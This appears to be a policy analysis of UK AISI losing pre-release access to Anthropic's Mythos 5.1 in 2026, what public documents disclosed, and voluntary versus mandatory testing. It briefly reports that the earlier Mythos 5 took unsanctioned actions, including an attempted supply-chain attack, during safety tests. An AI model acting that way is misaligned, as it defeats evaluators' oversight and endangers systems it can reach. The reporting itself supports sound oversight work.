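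A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Its anonymous sources traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan writes that both companies declined to comment and the White House did not reply.

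Nobody has said on the record that a White House request kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It is the most likely explanation, given the official's remark about every new model and Anthropic's mention of coordinating with the government. But it doesn't easily explain how UK AISI could test GPT-6 Astra before 3 September. Either US agencies had finished with Astra early enough to allow that, or the policy had exceptions.

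On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the government had been working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Bloomberg called this a reversal of US policy. Narayan's word "retain" suggests Britain had never lost access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss.

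The length of the gap depends on the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time from 25 September, when the British official confirmed the request, to Narayan's speech. But Mythos 5.1 had already been out for more than three weeks by 25 September, and Narayan didn't say that UK AISI had received it, so the gap for that model was at least 41 days.

UK AISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of Mythos 5.1 since then. On 23 October it published an investigation into why the earlier Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack during its July tests. By 11 November Anthropic had released the next version, Mythos 5.2. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. It is unclear whether UK AISI also had access to Mythos 5.2 before release. Whether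 it did would be a better test of the October arrangement than a speech.

### What an official could read on 1 September

On release day, a British cyber defence official who wanted to know what Mythos 5.1 could do and how well its safeguards worked had three relevant public documents from Anthropic: the model's system card, the Transparency Hub and the company's April 2025 OECD report. Anthropic also has a newer OECD report, but it probably appeared a month after the release, since the OECD published nearly all of the 2026 reports on 2 October.

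| Document | Abilities of Mythos 5.1 | Safeguards of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| System card, 1 September 2026 | Strongest cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released; could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon | Looser than Fable 5.1's in biology and cybersecurity; direct access only for vetted users |
| Transparency Hub, commitments page updated 23 July 2026 | Nothing | Only general measures, such as checks on cybersecurity professionals who want fuller access to some models |
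| OECD report, 15 April 2025 | Nothing | Nothing; mostly links to the Hub |

The system card was by far the most useful. Anthropic writes in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. The official could combine this with what UK AISI already knew about Mythos 5 and conclude that the new model was probably at least as dangerous if misused. That would have justified warning network operators, but it didn't show how much further the new model could get on UK AISI's own cyber ranges.

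Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not functionally replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new chemical or biological weapons. UK AISI could have examined the same question with different tasks and experts, but an official with only the system card had no second opinion from the institute.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cyber evaluations had made it less certain. Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's July tests, so an official would naturally have asked whether Mythos 5.1 still behaved that way under the same conditions. The official couldn't tell from a rating of "low" for catastrophic harm, and UK AISI couldn't rerun its tests without the model.

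The system card gave the official less information about safeguards. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but this was about Fable 5.1, not Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 deliberately permits more work in biology and cybersecurity, so its safety depends more on whether Anthropic gives it to the right people, and the official would have had to trust the company's vetting.

Because Fable 5.1 was generally available, UK AISI could presumably have attacked its safeguards as an ordinary customer from the first day. This would have been only a partial workaround, because the safeguards would have blocked much of the hacking and biology that testers need to see to measure what the underlying model can do.

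In the system card, Anthropic also wrote that METR's test results were consistent with its own view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. METR's testing was independent, but it was not about the cyber abilities that would have worried a British network defender most.

The Hub added very little. Its page on voluntary commitments predates the model by more than five weeks. The page names UK AISI among the organisations that have tested Anthropic's models, so a reader on 1 September could easily have assumed that the institute had tested this one. The Hub also summarises individual models, and Anthropic told the OECD in 2025 that it updates the Hub with each release, but any summary of Mythos 5.1 would presumably have repeated facts from the system card.

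The only model Anthropic names in its OECD report is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most useful answer for this purpose is Anthropic's statement that it publishes a system card or an addendum with every model release, so the official would at least have known which document to look for.

### Whether a better report would have helped

Anthropic could have filed a much better report. If it had answered every question in version 2.0 at length in August 2026, and the OECD had published the answers at once, the official could have learned who approves a release, what evidence that person needs, and perhaps whether a missing outside test can delay a launch. That would have been useful in a week when Anthropic launched a model without a test that Britain expected.

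It would not have helped answer the official's questions about Mythos 5.1 itself. Companies describe their general practice in these reports, and Anthropic was unlikely to reveal an unreleased model's abilities on the OECD's website. If Anthropic had waited until 1 September to describe them, the official could have read the same facts in the system card that day.

The answer to the new question about government institutes could even have misled the official. Anthropic could truthfully have answered yes, because UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June. Without a model name next to the answer, a reader in September could not have known that it didn't apply to Mythos 5.1.

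A separate entry for each test would have been better on this point. If Anthropic had published one for Mythos 5.1 at launch on 1 September, the absence of UK AISI from it would have shown the public that the institute didn't have the model, about a week before they learned this from a newspaper. The institute already knew, so the main benefit would have been to journalists and MPs. MPs in particular lacked information. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to ask for an urgent meeting, complaining that a request it had made in July had not been confirmed until that week.

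There is no sign that anyone treated the OECD report, or even the system card, as a substitute for giving UK AISI access to the model. The British government kept seeking access, and Anthropic never publicly argued that its documents were enough. Officials may have had to rely on the system card for a time because they had nothing better.

It is more plausible that an American test replaced the British one. American organisations reportedly had the model before release, and the White House reportedly wanted its own agencies to go first. For British officials, an American test is a poor substitute unless Washington shares the results, and the administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI also has less money. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth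 of UK AISI's, and uses a newer name for it, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Access that depends on goodwill

UK AISI's voluntary agreements are with developers, but in September a developer's willingness may not have been enough. If the reports about the White House are right, the institute also needed the consent of the US government, which had far more influence over the companies than Britain did. The US government had shown in June that it could force Anthropic to withdraw a model from customers.

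Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would help in some cases but might not have helped in this one. Parliament could require a test before a model is sold in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. Such a law would have been more likely to cover Fable 5.1. The two are the same model, so testing Fable 5.1 might have been nearly as good if the law let testers turn the safeguards off.

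The EU's experience also suggests that legal powers don't guarantee early access. The Next Web, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks but didn't have Mythos 5.1. The comparison is imperfect because the European Commission, not ENISA, has the power to demand access under the AI Act.

Goodwill produced some results. OpenAI let UK AISI test Astra although no law required it, and Britain regained early access to at least some models through diplomacy within weeks, much faster than Parliament could have passed a bill. Anthropic was also open to some outside scrutiny. According to Semafor, on 9 September it promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed the cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

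Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without UK AISI's involvement four weeks after the institute disclosed Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions. The timing could make other testers nervous about publishing unwelcome findings, but there is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and the restriction applied to every organisation outside the United States.

Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any agreement like October's will hold, according to NDTV Profit. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, had been blunter in September, calling any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That may prove too pessimistic, but a minister had to lobby to restore the arrangement, and it could lapse again with the next model.

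On 4 September, before the Financial Times story, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. By the end of November the government still hadn't made testing compulsory. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks, and he hopes to reach it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In the meantime, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, though companies can still decline it.
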